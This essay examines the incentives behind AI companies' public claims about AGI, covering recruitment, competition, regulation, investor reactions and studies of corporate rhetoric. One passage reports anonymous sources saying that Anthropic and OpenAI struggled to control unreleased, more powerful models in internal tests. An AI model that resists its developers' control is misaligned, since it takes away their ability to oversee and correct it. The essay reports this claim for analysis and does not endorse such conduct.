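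A laboratory that seems close to AGI appeals to researchers because many want to work on something historic and many receive part of their pay in shares. A laboratory that has already built AGI offers them less to do, so recruitment favours saying that AGI is very close rather than that it has arrived. Recruitment also limits exaggeration, because new employees soon see the internal models for themselves. Altman's statement in July that AGI was very close fits the recruitment incentive better than Brockman's statement in September, though neither was speaking mainly to job applicants.

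Competition can make a company choose a vague claim now over a well-tested one later. In the earlier example, the company is 70% sure it has built AGI. If it could wait for a test that settles the question, it could make the precise claim, worth $1.5 billion, after a good result and say nothing after a bad one. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × $1.5 billion, or $1.05 billion on average, compared with $0.9 billion for making the vague claim today. But if there is a 30% chance that a rival will claim AGI first and take all the benefit, waiting is worth only about $0.74 billion, which is less than the vague claim.

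Rivals' launches can also hurt a company directly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and US companies quickly responded with products of their own. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that between July 15 and 17, the price of contracts that track OpenAI's expected share price fell by 5.0%, and that of similar contracts for Anthropic fell by 1.8%. Kimi K3 may not have caused the falls, because these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, often in small volumes, and the US–Iran war escalated again during the same days. Still, an executive who saw the falls would have a reason to want the next headline to be about their own company.

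### Governments and a frightened public

It is harder to predict what a company will say to influence regulation. Executives who want access to ministers, public money or a say in new rules benefit when politicians think AI is extremely powerful, but the same belief can lead to rules that slow the company down. A large laboratory may accept costly rules if smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. A company that expects to lose from regulation will probably describe its models as ordinary software.

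Public fear is a stronger reason for restraint. In an August 2026 podcast, quoted by Windows Central, Altman complained that many people building AI had been saying "there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" but that they would race ahead anyway. He thought the industry had made its technology sound scary and explained it badly. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Siegler thought such proclamations would do nothing to calm the growing backlash against AI. If OpenAI had cared only about reassuring people, Brockman would probably have talked about how useful Astra is and avoided the term AGI.

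Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious, since a specific claim can lead to a lawsuit. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes how some companies respond by wording their binding annual reports cautiously and making bolder claims in promotional material, investor-day videos and social media. OpenAI's behaviour around the Astra launch fits this pattern only partly. Its forum slogan was bolder than its launch page, and its president was bolder still in conversation. But the launch page is also promotional, and a company following this strategy closely would probably have mentioned AGI there.

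A company may also keep quiet about its best work for ordinary commercial reasons. If OpenAI announced that a much better model would be ready in six months, some customers would wait for it, and rivals would learn what was possible.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Companies' public statements can lag behind their models' abilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the matter, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to these sources, the companies have struggled to control the models in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be safely released.

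The sources are anonymous, and those who want to slow AI development may have a reason to make the models sound alarming. The article also doesn't quantify "far more powerful". But some of the evidence is public. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased version of Claude, and OpenAI also used an unreleased model to find its hundreds of mathematical results. Mills also reports that the internal models are not yet superintelligent, which leaves open whether any of them is AGI.

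If the account is right, a critic who finds that Astra fails at a simple task has shown a weakness in Astra, but not necessarily in OpenAI's best model. Executives have also seen systems that their critics have not, so a statement that outsiders find exaggerated may seem modest to them. But a company can always defend its claims by citing a model that nobody else can test. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that "can be called AGI" by the end of 2026. If the company announces one and keeps it internal, outsiders will not be able to check the claim without special access.

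Withholding the most advanced models could become normal. Employees and outside researchers are debating whether companies should use these models only internally, perhaps selling narrower products based on them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. If releases slowed or stopped, tests of public models would become a steadily worse guide to the companies' progress.

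### How investors react to new models

Several economists have studied whether AI announcements move markets. If they do, companies have a financial reason to make announcements sound important.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use with data on 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) from a service that connects users to more than 400 models. They then identified companies whose share prices tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. Around releases by leading AI developers, these companies' shares beat those of the least exposed companies by 1.7% over five days. The gap was 0.9% after the usual statistical adjustments, with only moderately strong evidence. Releases by other developers had less effect. The gains went to companies exposed to AI in general, so they do not show that a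 launch benefits the laboratory behind it.

Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. If investors expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save today, so interest rates should rise. Rates should also rise if investors think AI might kill everyone, because their savings would then be useless. But long-term rates fell around the dates of 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

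In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Neither result would be expected if investors thought each launch brought an age of abundance closer. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, including that AI may shift wealth toward rich households that save a lot, which would push rates down even if growth speeds up.

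*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which checks an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, makes their result harder to interpret. It covers 47 releases, including 23 "open-weight" models that anyone can download. Rates fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed models and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between those releases and the rest. Investors seem to react to new models, but these studies do not show that they react to the prospect of AGI.

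Investors sometimes react strongly to claims they have not been able to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and reported that the final training run for the underlying base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. One outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% between January 24 and 27, apparently because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. Taboga notes that most of the cost claims came from DeepSeek itself and that later analyses raised doubts about them. Companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so the claims may not explain the whole fall.

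None of these studies isolates the effect of the word "AGI", and all came out before Brockman's briefing. A researcher could measure that effect by showing investors the same test results with and without the phrase "AGI era" and asking what they would pay for the shares.

### What studies of company language can show

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traces the vocabulary of OpenAI's public texts. The word "safety" was rare between 2016 and 2018. Its use rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, when it began to appear in phrases about risk and governance. In those years, ChatGPT also became widely used and Congress held hearings on AI. OpenAI may have been responding to political pressure, but it also had many more users to keep safe, and word counts cannot show how much each mattered.

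Companies that do not develop leading models also talk about AI more than they used to. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* reports that the number of listed companies in mainland China that mentioned AI in their quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380% between late 2022 and mid-2025. It attributes part of the growth to exaggeration, arguing that companies could hardly have adopted AI that fast. This is plausible, but companies also had good reason to discuss ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, whether or not they were using it.

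*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Barkett argues that both men use the same rhetorical strategy to present their companies as authorities on the future. Since they write differently, Barkett thinks the strategy comes at least partly from their position as heads of AI companies. But two essays are a small sample, and two people who sincerely expected the same future might also describe it similarly.

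*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the idea of AGI shapes expectations far beyond what is technically feasible. It discusses this alongside OpenAI's fundraising, including a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese investor SoftBank in April 2025. Talk of AGI may well have helped attract that money. But OpenAI also had a very popular product by then, and investors could have backed the company for that reason without believing in AGI.

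### Belief, marketing or warning

People interpret the companies' talk of AGI in three main ways, as sincere belief, as marketing or as a warning.

The 2017 emails are evidence of sincerity, because they show OpenAI's founders risking their main funding over who would control an AGI. The founders have since devoted their careers to building one. Mills's sources are further evidence, because employees who fear that their own models are too dangerous to release are not helping to sell them. Even Brockman could be both vague and sincere, like the company in the example that is 70% sure.

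Sincerity explains why Brockman would feel that AGI had arrived, but it is weak evidence that he was right. AI laboratories attract people who already believed that AGI was possible, and their pay depends on its success, which makes it easier to go on believing.

People who see the talk as marketing can quote Altman's own phrase, "irrelevant marketing term". They can add that the boldest statements came in interviews and at a press event, where they carried the least risk, and that the company was trying to raise $30 billion at the time. The standard for AGI also seemed to shift to suit the occasion. On this reading, "Welcome to the AGI era" is a slogan, not meant to be judged as true or false.

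This reading does not easily explain some of what OpenAI volunteered. Altman admitted in July that the company's best model could not keep learning in real time, and the launch page showed a rival scoring higher than Astra on a well-known index. A clever marketer might include such admissions to make the other claims more believable. But if both boasts and admissions count as marketing, no evidence could count against this reading.

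The third group hears a warning. If AGI is close, governments and workers need time to prepare, and the people who build it have a duty to say so even if they also profit. Hassabis called for urgent action in his July essay, and Altman described his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Limits would restrict OpenAI's own work, so supporting them is more credible than a statement that commits the company to nothing, at least if OpenAI would have to obey them.

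Sceptics reply that a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and that limits on everyone would protect whoever is ahead. They have a point, but the warning could still be correct. Vagueness is a bigger problem, because to give a useful warning a company has to say what a system can do and what people should prepare for. Hassabis and OpenAI's chief scientist have done something like this, but Brockman did not when he greeted reporters.

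A person can believe a claim, profit from it and think the public needs to hear it at the same time. A mixture of belief and marketing best explains the "AGI era" briefing. OpenAI's flotation should provide better evidence, because a prospectus is subject to much stricter rules than an interview. A prospectus that defined AGI and said OpenAI had built it would be strong evidence of sincerity. Leaving AGI out would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because lawyers would advise even a sincere company to be careful.

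### Why a motive does not make a claim false

Suppose that, before hearing from a company, an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that it has built AGI. The investor also thinks that the company would announce AGI 90% of the time if it had it, and 60% of the time if it did not. After an announcement, the chance that the company has AGI is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

The investor has learned very little from the announcement. If the motive to exaggerate were so strong that the company would announce AGI whether or not it had achieved it, the chance would stay at 20% rather than fall below it. A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, but does not make it evidence of the opposite.

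The exception is when companies without AGI are more likely to announce it than companies that have it. An announcement should then lower the investor's estimate. This could happen if weaker companies were more desperate for money. Wen and Guo's main result does not show this, since heavy talk about AI did not reliably predict either higher or lower investment later.

When a company has a strong motive to make a claim, there is good reason to ask for evidence that does not depend on its word. OpenAI had a great deal to gain from disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture, and it was struggling to raise money during the same weeks. But anyone can check the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, without having to trust OpenAI.
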